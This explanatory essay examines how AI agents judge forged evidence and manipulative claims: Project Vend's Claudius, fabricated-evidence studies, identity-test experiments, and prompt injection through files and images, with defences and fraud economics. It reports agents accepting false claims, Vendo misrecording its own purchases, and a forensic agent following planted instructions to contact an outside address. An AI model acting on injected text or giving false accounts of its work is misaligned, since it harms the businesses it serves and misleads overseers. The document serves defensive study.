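Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that weeks of conversation had filled Claudius's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than its public models. Both explanations are plausible, and both make the result less alarming for a shop whose agent handles one short refund claim at a time. However, the agents were dealing with reporters who wanted snacks, and a professional fraudster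 would be more patient and have more convincing documents.

### What Anthropic changed

The newsroom trial was part of a longer experiment that *Project Vend* (2025) describes in Anthropic's own offices. After a poor first phase, the company moved Claudius to newer models and gave it better tools, but added no new defences against manipulation. The tools included customer records, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, although Anthropic notes that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

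One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. It had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The same approach could work for evidence, because an agent that must check a record before paying doesn't need to become suspicious first.

Adding a supervisor, Seymour, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Different image-checking models also tend to miss the same generated pictures. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, also discusses how groups of agents tend to slide back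 into acting like helpful assistants. Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) that when agents summarise for one another, the label marking a claim as unverified can get lost.

Claudius sometimes accepted claims without any evidence. During a vote to name the new chief executive, it believed an employee who said that an entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". After further confusion, it announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to take back control.

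Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs had already reached a similar view after running seven machines with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls all the company's agents "very sycophantic". One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It helped when Andon Labs or a well-meaning customer reminded the agents of their profit goal.

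### A forged letter that failed

By June 2026, a newer agent had rejected a forged letter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write the letter, which was on hotel letterhead, named senior Fortune staff, and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved.

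The rejection is encouraging, but it involved only one letter, and Vendo may have objected more to the request than to the letter. The staff had also been asking for firearms and marijuana. When Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson heard about the rejection, he said he was relieved that it wasn't easy to get illegal goods from an AI. A better test would be a forged letter asking for something ordinary, such as 200 extra lunches on the hotel's account.

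Vendo's own records were also unreliable. Overwhelmed by simultaneous requests, it recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. An agent that checks a customer's claim against records like these could reject a true claim because of its own mistake.

Agents have become better at running businesses, but a model could improve a great deal at pricing and purchasing without becoming more careful about documents. Petersson told Fortune that, a year after Andon Labs installed the machine at Anthropic, he didn't think humans could do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a year in the vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, compared with $10,900 for Claude Opus 4.7. These balances don't show how either model would respond to forged board minutes.

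### Belief in false evidence that reads well

The vending machine cases are anecdotes, so they don't show how often fabricated evidence fools an agent. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much fabricated evidence changes a model's belief in a false claim. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles on eight subjects, including health and sports, into false claims at three levels of difficulty. The easy claims openly contradicted known facts, while the hard ones stayed close to the article but shifted its logic or left out important context. The dataset has 200 claims for each subject at each level, or 4,800 in total.

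Each claim came with fabricated written evidence that was hard to disprove, such as expert statements or supposed leaks. GPT-4.1 wrote the evidence too, and revised it over several rounds to remove anything that conflicted with common knowledge. The tested models then rated their belief in the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the hard claims an average of 1.94. Unrevised evidence slightly lowered its score, to 1.72, perhaps because clumsy support made the claim look worse. One round of revision raised the score to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. Across the seven models, belief in false claims rose by 93% on average. (One of the seven is Qwen-turbo with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so there are really six models.)

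The percentage is less informative than the scores, because the scale starts at 1 and the easiest claims start near the bottom. GPT-5's belief score for easy claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but stayed below the midpoint of 3. Its score for hard claims rose by only about 102% but ended well above the midpoint. An agent that approved any claim it scored above the midpoint would have been wrong much more often about the hard claims.

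The false evidence also affected the advice that models gave. Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions that people might ask before making a decision, such as whether to get vaccinated. When given the false evidence, GPT-5 changed 29% of its suggestions, often from cautious to riskier ones.

More capable models were not clearly safer. After seeing the evidence, GPT-5 had only a slightly lower belief score on hard claims than GPT-3.5-turbo, at 3.91 against 4.07. Qwen-turbo's belief after seeing the evidence was 23.1% higher with reasoning switched on than with it off. The researchers think that reasoning leads a model to favour a coherent story over what it already knows. They also suggest that larger models are more susceptible, but this is less convincing. Qwen2.5-72B ended with a higher score on hard claims than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also started higher, and the evidence moved its score by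 only 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model.

It isn't obvious what score a sensible reader should have given. Human experts rated the fabricated evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility, so it would probably have swayed many people who had no other information. All 4,800 claims are false, so the study can't show whether the models would have responded more strongly to genuine evidence for true claims, and without that comparison nobody can work out a likelihood ratio. A model that believes well-documented claims will usually be right where forgers are rare, but will do badly where anyone can have a chatbot polish their evidence.

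Background knowledge seems to help agents judge evidence. GPT-5's final score on hard claims was 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sports, perhaps because it knows more about medicine than about particular matches. A refund agent has even less knowledge to draw on, since its training data can't show whether a particular mug arrived broken.

The evidence in this study was text, so the figures don't apply to photographs or bank statements. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra also need testing to find out whether they are as easy to sway.

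### Warning the model about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require disproving the evidence. A separate model, the analyst, first reads each item and notes what the item seems designed to make the reader believe, and how, for example through selective quotation. The model judging the claim sees this warning before the evidence.

The table shows GPT-5's average belief in the false claims, with and without the warnings.

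| False claims | No evidence | Revised evidence | With a warning from GPT-4.1 | With a warning from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 | 2.86 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 3.65 | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| Hard | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 |

The warnings lowered belief in every case, but never to its level without any evidence. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, which cut belief by an average of 31.8% across the four models tested. However, GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and a shop can't expect its warnings to come from the same model the forger used. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings, the average cut was 11.0%.

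A greater concern is that the analyst might also attach warnings to honest people's evidence. To show that an analyst can recognise intent, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the fabricated evidence by whether it supported the claim directly, supported it indirectly or opposed it. GPT-5 classed about 99% of it as supporting the claim. But honest evidence also supports its claim, as when a customer sends a shop a photograph of a mug that really is broken. If the analyst attaches a warning to everything persuasive, the agent will become more suspicious of everyone, and the likelihood ratio of the evidence may not improve. Testing the defence on true claims with genuine evidence would show whether this happens.

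### Identity tests that a model writes and grades itself

An agent may identify a claim as one it can't verify and still reason its way to a verdict. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five AI models that the user had helped to develop them. None accepted this on the user's word alone. The researchers then asked the models to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, answered any that the models provided, and asked for a verdict.

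| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote questions, but said they tested knowledge and not identity | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded a test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded a test | Accepted the user as its original developer |

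The researchers prepared their answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond what the public would know, welcomed the user back to the team and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral's test included a question about an undisclosed dataset, but Mistral had no way to grade the answer.

A model can't expose an impostor by asking questions, because it has no independent way to check the answers. An impostor can look up a public answer or ask another chatbot for it. If the answer is secret and the model doesn't know it, the model can judge only whether the reply sounds right, and an invented one can. Harder questions don't help, since the model can't check those answers either.

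Suppose that one in 1,000 people who claim to be a model's developer is telling the truth, and that 95% of real developers and 50% of impostors pass the test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:999 to about 1:526. More than 99% of the people the model called "verified" would be impostors.

A real identity check depends on a *trust anchor*, something outside the conversation that the checker already has good reason to trust. When an agent sends someone a nonce to sign, the anchor is the certificate authority that certifies whose key it is. When a shop's agent asks for an order number, the anchor is the shop's order database. An order number is weak proof of identity, because anyone who has seen the packing slip can repeat it, but the agent can check it against the database.

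The false verdicts did little damage in this experiment. Qwen and Mistral said that being "verified" gave the user no new access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and passwords. But Abbas and Xu tested only chatbots, not agents that could issue refunds or change an account. If such an agent saved "identity verified" to its memory, it might later rely on that note without any record of its source. Abbas and Xu recommend that a separate security system establish the user's identity, and that nothing a model says in conversation should change it.

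The study tested only five models, each in a staged conversation, so it can't show how often models make this mistake. It does show that the mistake is avoidable, because Claude and ChatGPT gave the right answer with no more access to employee records than the others had.

### Concessions without any evidence

Some customers offer no evidence and try to persuade the agent instead. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 manipulative messages for customer-service agents in ten kinds of business, each meant to get something the agent's rules didn't allow. Zhang sent them to five models and had two AI judges score each reply from 0 to 5 for how far the model complied. A score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer.

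Success rates varied widely by type of business. About 56% of attempts on airline agents succeeded, compared with 28% for hotel front desks, 13% to 17% for banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines, and 2% to 6% for healthcare, housing and second-hand marketplaces. After adjusting for these differences, the success rate was 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. Attempts succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so newer models aren't necessarily harder to persuade.

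The 100 messages were spread over ten businesses, so the airline result may reflect a few especially effective scripts. The judges were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were also among the models being tested. The agents had no tools, so a "success" meant that an agent agreed to a concession in its reply, and no money changed hands. A real airline's booking system might have blocked many of the concessions.

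However, the test stopped after one reply, and real customers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of success, a customer who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 49% of the time. Attempts by the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but the single-reply rate probably understates a persistent customer's chance of success. Long, for example, needed more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine.

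These figures give operators a reason to test how their agent handles claims made without evidence before they invest in better checks. If an agent gives refunds to 20% of the people who argue with it without offering evidence, a forgery detector won't prevent those refunds.

### Trust, access and perception

Agents might accept bad evidence because they can't detect what is wrong with it, can't access its source, or too readily believe what people tell them.

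Poor perception is a problem with photographs, since general-purpose models miss many AI-generated ones. They can also misread real photographs. Luna, the Claude-based agent that runs Andon Labs' later shop in San Francisco, repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks an employee to remove it, according to IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But better vision would not have helped with the forged board minutes, which Claudius read correctly and then believed, or with the evidence in *The Facade of Truth*, which was plain text.

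Lack of access to the source matters more. The models that Wan and colleagues tested had to judge each claim from the fabricated evidence and their own knowledge, without the original article. None of the five models in the developer experiment could consult a staff list. An agent without the source can't find out the truth, but it can say so, as Claude and ChatGPT did. The missing source therefore doesn't explain why an agent would claim to know the answer.

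The remaining explanation is that the models are too ready to believe what they're given, which Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame on training for helpfulness. The office experiments fit this explanation, and so does the effect of reminding agents about profit. It's still a suspicion, because neither company reports training a model differently and repeating the experiment. The models also didn't believe everything. All five rejected the bare claim to be a developer, and GPT-5 became slightly more sceptical of hard claims when the evidence was clumsy. They seem to judge how convincing the material is while paying too little attention to who could have produced it. This is especially risky now that a forger can have another model revise the material until it is convincing.

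A more direct experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give an agent a mix of genuine and forged documents and a working way to reach the source, then count how often the agent contacted the source. Until then, an operator can require a check instead of leaving the choice to the agent, as Anthropic did when it made Claudius look up prices. A rule that only Andon Labs could change who ran the business would have been enough to defeat the forged minutes.

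## Attacks and harms that come with collecting evidence

A business that asks for a photograph or a PDF has to process a file that the claimant chose, and that file can contain an attack on the agent as well as misleading evidence. Making the agent check a record before it pays doesn't protect it from such an attack. The business then has to store or delete the file and explain its decision, and the request causes honest customers some trouble.

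### Instructions inside the evidence

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the claimant's document through the same channel, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone adds text to the document, such as "approve this claim", and the model treats it as an instruction. Unlike the forged board minutes, which gave Claudius a false reason to stop charging, an injected instruction doesn't have to give a reason.

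*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection in criminal investigations, where AI models now help to search seized devices and the suspect may have written most of the text the models process. Its taxonomy classifies an attack by its objective, technique, location in the evidence and method of concealment. The five techniques are destroying evidence, hiding it, obstructing the analysis, falsifying content and injecting instructions. The first four are old, and AI models have made the fifth much easier. A single sentence can be both a falsehood and an injection, because a person may read it as a claim to check while a model follows it as an instruction.

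The researchers planted text files on disk images and had an AI agent examine them. They achieved three effects:

- The agent reported that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses.
- It wrote a false warning about corrupted data to the examiner's computer.
- It contacted an outside web address, which could have alerted a suspect to the investigation.

In the third case, the model considered that the text might be an attack and complied anyway. Each result comes from one recorded run with a small model on a local computer. In wider testing, larger models complied less often, and many attacks failed because the agent never opened the planted file. A claims agent is more exposed to planted files because it opens every file it requests.

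Human reviewers may miss such attacks because people and models get different content from the same file. Software can extract text for the model that is invisible in a PDF viewer. Reviewers may also read only the agent's summary. Conversely, in the rhinoceros test, the examiner could see the animals, but the software passed the agent only text. When the researchers gave two models access to the pictures, the attack failed against one of them.

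### How often injection works

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the same instructions into the text of 191 documents and into images of their pages. Some instructions were to add a marker to the model's answer, and others were to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Marker, in text | Marker, in image | Replacement, in text | Replacement, in image |
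|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

A shop could therefore convert every document to page images as a partial defence. It would need to test its own model first, since Qwen still replaced its answer in 78% of cases. Images also made some answers worse. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text, though four of the six models lost little or nothing. Larger type and higher resolution made Qwen more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so making images sharper to help an agent read receipts would also make attacks more likely to succeed.

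In *MMSkillRisk* (2026), agents adopted instructions from images in 45.3% of cases, and attacks with the same objective were more effective in images than in text. Those images came inside "skills", packages of guidance that an agent loads to follow, so the agents had more reason to obey them than they would instructions in a customer's photograph.

Attack success rates vary widely between models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Newer or larger models are not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on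 average across models, but 26.3% against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks can also make it look safer than it is. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, but in only seven against the earlier Claude Sonnet 5. When Anthropic added a filter that screens incoming material, the number for Fable 5.1 fell to 18 scenarios. Few people would go to this much trouble for one small refund, but an organised fraudster might. None of these tests used a refund agent, so an operator would have to test its own.

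### Separating reading from paying

A more dependable defence is to deny the model that reads the file anything it could misuse, such as tools or access to customer records. It fills in a short form with the merchant, date, amount and order number, and ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date. A second model, or a set of rules, then decides the claim from the form without seeing the file.

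An instruction to issue a refund then reaches a model that can't issue one, and the instruction won't fit in a number field. It could still pass through a free-text field such as "description of damage", so the designer should replace that field with a list of choices. This design adds a processing step and loses details that the form has no field for.

A structured record can still contain a false amount. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn invented business documents into structured records, and prompt injection succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. That figure overstates the danger from documents, because in half of the trials the researchers added the instruction to the prompt. The rate was 57.0% when the instruction was in the document. The overall figure is also high because three of the models were small open ones, against which injection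 succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The strongest of the five models, a Claude Sonnet model, failed in 10.7% of trials overall but in 45% of trials with an instruction to change a value. GPT-4o failed in every trial with that instruction. A false amount has the same format as a true one, so the form's checks would accept it. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources, and a shop can do this by checking the amount against its own order record. If the shop has no such record, separating the models protects its money and data from an injected command, but a false value can still affect its decision.

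Some files mislead a model without containing any instructions. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000. A manager sees $1,000, while a model that reads the stored data gets 1,000,000. Such mismatches misled all four chat assistants and three of the four coding agents that Li tested, in at least nine of every ten trials. Reading the pages as images would avoid the problem, but costs about a hundred times as much as extracting the text. Li's program reconstructs most of what a person would see in about half a millisecond per document. It is simpler for a shop to refuse spreadsheets, since few customers need one to prove a purchase.

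Filters that look for hidden instructions are a useful extra defense. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) shows that a filter often misses an attack if it sees only the text extracted from a PDF, because extraction discards the signs that some of it was invisible. The paper's detector, which also examines the PDF's structure, correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set. All the documents were artificial, and the researchers don't claim that the result carries over to real ones.

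The filter would flag mostly honest people. If one upload in 1,000 contained an injection, and the filter wrongly flagged honest files at the same rate as it missed attacks, it would flag more than 40 honest files for every attack it caught. Many scanners add an invisible layer of text to make pages searchable, so hidden text doesn't prove bad intent. A flagged file should go to a model without tools or to a person, and the flag should not count against the claimant.

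Warning the agent in its instructions takes less effort, but it can make the agent miss more deceptions. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tested agents with deceptive requests backed by images, documents and other media. On its Chinese tasks, a safety prompt cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of deceptions the model missed rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The prompt may have made the model more reluctant to act on anything, which would also delay honest claims.

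### Flaws in the software that opens files

Ordinary software has to decode a photograph, PDF or Office file before a model sees it. These formats are complicated, and the specification for Office files alone runs to more than 5,000 pages. A mistake in the decoder can let a specially made file run its own code on the computer that opens it. The attacker then has whatever access the decoder has, however careful the model is.

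In 2021, Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging service Signal, reported flaws in Cellebrite's software, which police use to extract data from phones. The flaws could let a file on a seized phone take over the examiner's computer and alter the software's reports. Breitinger and colleagues cite this case as a forerunner of prompt injection, because in both the evidence acts on the system that examines it.

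A business can remove known flaws by updating its software promptly. To guard against unknown ones, it can open each upload in an isolated environment that has no network connection, passwords or other customers' files, and discard that environment afterwards. It can also accept fewer formats and limit file sizes. Isolation adds some delay and engineering work, and accepting fewer formats means rejecting some customers' genuine files.

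Many systems also convert each upload to a plain image before passing it on. This removes most hidden code, but also the signatures and file structure that other checks need. The programs that run those checks on the original file also decode it, so they need the same isolation.

A hostile file can do damage without running any code. If it is too long for the model, or makes the software stop partway, the agent may see only the part the claimant wanted it to read. An agent that couldn't process the whole file should ask for another copy rather than accept the file because it found no problems in the part it read.

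### Leaks of stored evidence

Discord, a chat platform, asked some users to confirm their age with photographs of government IDs. On 25 September 2025, the company discovered that someone had entered its customer-service system through a vendor's compromised device, according to its *Notice of Data Incident*. About 70,000 users may have had their ID photographs exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than two million.

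According to Fortune (2026), Discord emphasised that the breach was at a contractor, 5CA. That made little difference to the people in the photographs. A shop that sends customers' documents to an outside agent vendor takes a similar risk.

Two months earlier, about 72,000 images had leaked from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they might date, according to Fortune (2025). They included 13,000 selfies and photo IDs that users had submitted to verify their accounts. The images dated from before February 2024, so the company had kept them for at least 17 months. The programmer Willison adds in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* that many contained location data.

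A stolen photo of an ID is very useful for making a false claim because the document is real. A forgery detector should pass it, and the name, number and date of birth will match official records. A thief who also has the owner's selfie may pass a check that requires one. Template services can combine the stolen details with a different portrait, and the owner can't change their date of birth as they could a password. A leaked bank statement also helps forgers by showing them what the bank's genuine files look like.

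When one company leaks customers' ID photographs, checks at other companies become weaker too. Suppose 95% of honest applicants and 2% of impostors can supply a matching photograph of a genuine ID. An honest applicant is then 47.5 times as likely to pass as an impostor, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. If leaks let 20% of impostors supply such a photograph, the ratio falls to 4.75 for every lender that relies on this check, including lenders that have never had a leak.

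This use of the stolen documents is a likely danger, but it is not well documented. ThaiCERT's *Discord Discloses Data Breach After Hackers Stole Information from Customer Support System* reports researchers' warnings that the data could fuel fraud, particularly in cryptocurrency. Discord told users it had found no evidence of harmful misuse, but a company would rarely learn that someone had used its customer's licence to borrow money elsewhere.

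The surest protection is not to keep the document. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) includes advice that companies store only essential data and securely discard verification material after verifying the person. A lender could instead record what it checked, how and when. Better still, it could use a proof that reveals only the fact it needs. Asking for a fresh signature from the applicant's device also makes a stolen photograph less useful, though it excludes people without a suitable device.

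Once a company deletes a document, it can't re-examine it if the customer later disputes the decision. A shop that deletes all its damage photographs also can't recognise one when someone submits it again. It could keep a fingerprint of each picture's general appearance for matching and delete the picture when the time for disputes has passed. But a match might be a coincidence, and with the earlier picture deleted, nobody could compare the two.

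Prompt injection makes a large store of evidence more dangerous, because an attacker may trick an agent that can read every customer's file into sending some of them out. An agent handling one claim should have access only to that claim. This makes it harder to compare claims for signs of organised fraud, so a separate program without access to claimants' messages should do that job.

### Explaining a rejection

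If an agent explains that it rejected a receipt because the total is wrong by $10, it helps an honest customer find a missing page but also shows a forger which figure to correct. Giving no reason reveals less to the forger, but the honest customer may send the same incomplete receipt again.

Suppose 10,000 people make claims, 500 of them falsely, and a check passes 90% of honest claimants and 10% of dishonest ones at the first attempt. Everyone who fails tries once more. Without an explanation, 30% of the honest people succeed on the second attempt, and so do 10% of the dishonest ones. With a detailed explanation, the figures are 90% and 50%. (These rates are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured real ones.)

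| Policy | Honest claimants refused | False claims paid | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 950 | 50 | 9 |
| Second attempt, no explanation | 665 | 95 | 4.9 |
| Second attempt, detailed explanation | 95 | 275 | 1.8 |

With the explanation, 570 more honest people get through in this example, but 180 more false claims are paid. A shop might accept that for a $15 mug. A lender might not for a $50,000 loan, though a wrong refusal would also be far more serious for an honest applicant.

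Retrying helps attackers even when they learn only whether each attempt succeeded. In the Gray Swan tests that Anthropic reports, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.4% with one attempt to 4.8% with 15. Liu and colleagues found that page images protected two of three models against some kinds of injection, but that trying up to eight versions of an instruction removed most of this protection.

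A business can limit attempts, but it should count them by order or payment rather than by account, since organised fraudsters have many accounts. The limit will also block some honest people with bad cameras, who will then need a person to review their case.

Silence also protects less than it seems to. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial product may give every customer the same prompts and workflow, so an attacker can buy a copy and study it in private. A fraudster could do the same with a refund agent that a vendor sells to thousands of shops. Some businesses also can't legally stay silent. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons.

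How much it helps a forger to explain a rejection depends on the check. If a shop rejects a receipt because the font looks wrong, a forger can use a better font. If it rejects the receipt because no card payment matches it, the shop can say so, since redrawing the receipt won't create a payment. An honest customer who paid with a different card can then point that out. When a decision has to rest on a detector's score, the agent can say what other evidence it would accept and leave out the flaw it found.

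### Costs for honest claimants

Most people asked for evidence are honest, but some of them can't supply it. A blind customer may struggle to photograph a hairline crack. Someone who has just moved may have no bill showing the new address, and a patient in hospital may miss a seven-day deadline. Others could comply but decide that a $15 refund isn't worth the trouble.

When a demand for evidence makes honest customers give up, the shop may mistake the drop in claims for prevented fraud. Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 claims are false, and that a new demand for photographs deters half of the false claimants and 10% of the honest ones. Claims fall by 1,200, but 950 of those were true. A manager who counted the whole drop as prevented fraud would be wrong about nearly four-fifths of it. To estimate how many honest claimants it is losing, the shop could contact a sample of people who gave up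 and offer them another way to claim. That takes staff time, and some of the people it pays will be dishonest.

A shop can reduce the burden by first checking the records it already has, such as the order, the delivery record and the customer's past claims, and then asking for a photograph only if it might change the decision. New customers will face more requests under this policy because they have no history, and a patient fraudster can build up a good history before making a false claim.

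People whose genuine evidence is rejected need a way to appeal with different evidence, such as a card payment record or a short video call showing the broken item. A second reviewer may also reject the same receipt, since people often reject real receipts. For small claims, paying them is often cheaper than reviewing an appeal.

Appeals can also expose people to new risks. The ID photographs stolen from Discord's contractor had been used to review appeals about age, so some of the people affected had handed over their documents only to challenge a decision. A company that asks for more sensitive evidence on appeal should delete it as soon as the appeal is over, and should let people choose a less intrusive route even if it is slower.

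## When asking for evidence reduces false claims and when it gives false assurance

Asking for evidence costs honest claimants time and sometimes their refund, so it is worth doing only if it stops enough false claims. For someone willing to lie, a false claim pays if

**p × G > c + q × F**

Here *p* is the chance that the agent accepts the claim, *G* the gain if it does, *c* the forging cost, *q* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty. *p* and *q* don't have to add up to one, because an agent can refuse a claim without concluding that anyone lied.

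In the SLED-1400 tests, general-purpose models caught 5.9% of pictures from the generator that was hardest to detect. If an agent catches fakes at that rate, someone who claims a $50 refund with a generated photograph that cost two cents can expect to gain about $47. The penalty for being caught would have to be about $797 before the claim stopped paying, and most shops impose no penalty beyond refusing the refund.

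The condition leaves out conscience, which presumably stops most people from making false claims, and resentment, which can encourage them. Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2021), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, cite a finding that policyholders were more likely to commit fraud if their insurer had paid them late or too little. A harsh policy meant to prevent fraud can therefore also cause some.

Each kind of check changes a different part of the condition.

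| Check or rule | Main effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Image or document detector | Lowers *p* | The forger picks a generator that it misses |
| Fresh video, signed photograph or attestation | Raises *c* | Recapture is easy, or one stolen key serves many claims |
| Source check | Lowers *p* | No independent record exists |
| Return of the goods | Lowers *G* | The shop pays before it inspects the parcel |
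| Payment limit | Lowers *G* | One person claims through many accounts |
| Random audit | Raises *q* and lowers *p* | The audit can't tell true from false |
| Deposit or account closure | Raises *F* | The chance of being caught is tiny |

### A photograph and a higher limit

Suppose a shop pays claims of up to $50 each without requiring evidence. It receives 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and every dishonest claimant asks for the maximum. The shop loses $2,500 to false claims.

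The shop then starts to require a photograph. Twenty of the dishonest claimants give up, and the agent catches 5.9% of the other 30, so about 28 false claims succeed. Because the shop now considers claims verified, it raises its limit to $500. It pays just over half as many false claims as before, but its loss rises to about $14,100.

The photograph did have some value. If the shop had kept the $50 limit, its loss would have fallen to about $1,410, saving roughly $1.09 per claim received. That saving has to cover the cost of processing the pictures and outweigh the harm to honest customers who can't supply one. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 20 people who gave up, and they may come back once they learn how easily a generated picture passes.

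The next table shows how high the limit could go before the shop lost more than under the first policy, assuming the same 30 people persist whatever the limit is.

| Share of the 30 caught | False claims paid | Loss with a $500 limit | Limit at which the loss is $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 28.2 | $14,115 | $89 |
| 50% | 15 | $7,500 | $167 |
| 83.3% | 5 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 95% | 1.5 | $750 | $1,667 |

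That assumption favors the shop, since a higher limit also raises *G*. If the $500 limit brought back the 20 people who had given up, the loss in the first row would be about $23,500. The higher limit helps honest customers whose losses exceed $50, so a shop might reasonably accept some extra fraud. But it should weigh that benefit against the $14,100 loss, rather than raise the limit because a photograph makes the claims seem safe.

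### What the economics of verification assumes

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in insurance. Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches: costly verification, where the insurer pays to find out the truth, and costly falsification, where the claimant pays to hide it.

The first approach goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In its insurance version, only the policyholder knows the size of a loss, but the insurer can learn it through a costly check that reveals it "without error". Without a check, the payment can't depend on what the policyholder says, because the policyholder would claim whatever paid most. The best fixed rule is therefore to leave small losses uninsured and to check and pay for larger ones, much like an ordinary deductible. A shop that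 pays every small claim without checking departs from this model and relies on its customers' honesty.

Townsend also showed that checking at random can be better than a fixed rule, because the threat of a check keeps people honest while the insurer pays for fewer of them. The forger's condition gives a simple version of this. If the agent audits a share *a* of claims, and an audit exposes a share *d* of the false ones it examines, then *q* is *a* × *d* and *p* is 1 − *a* × *d*. Lying stops paying when

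**a × d ≥ (G − c) ÷ (G + F)**

For a $50 refund, a $200 penalty and a negligible forging cost, the right-hand side is 20%, so a shop with perfect audits needs to audit only one claim in five. If the shop instead audits claims by showing each photograph to a model that catches 5.9% of forgeries, *a* × *d* is only 5.9% even when it audits every claim, and lying is still profitable on average.

Townsend's assumption that checking reveals the truth fails when the evidence being checked is easy to forge. But inspecting the returned mug or asking the carrier still comes fairly close to the kind of check Townsend had in mind.

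Harsher penalties can make up for fewer audits. In Townsend's model, a severe enough penalty lets the insurer audit almost nobody, but this is safe only because the audits never make mistakes. If an agent wrongly rejects some genuine receipts, severe penalties will fall on honest people too.

Random audits also take some discipline to maintain, because audits that deter everyone find no fraud, and a manager may decide that they are a waste of money. *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* examines insurers that can't commit in advance to verifying claims. An agent could at least keep checking claims at random after finding no fraud, provided its operator didn't switch the audits off.

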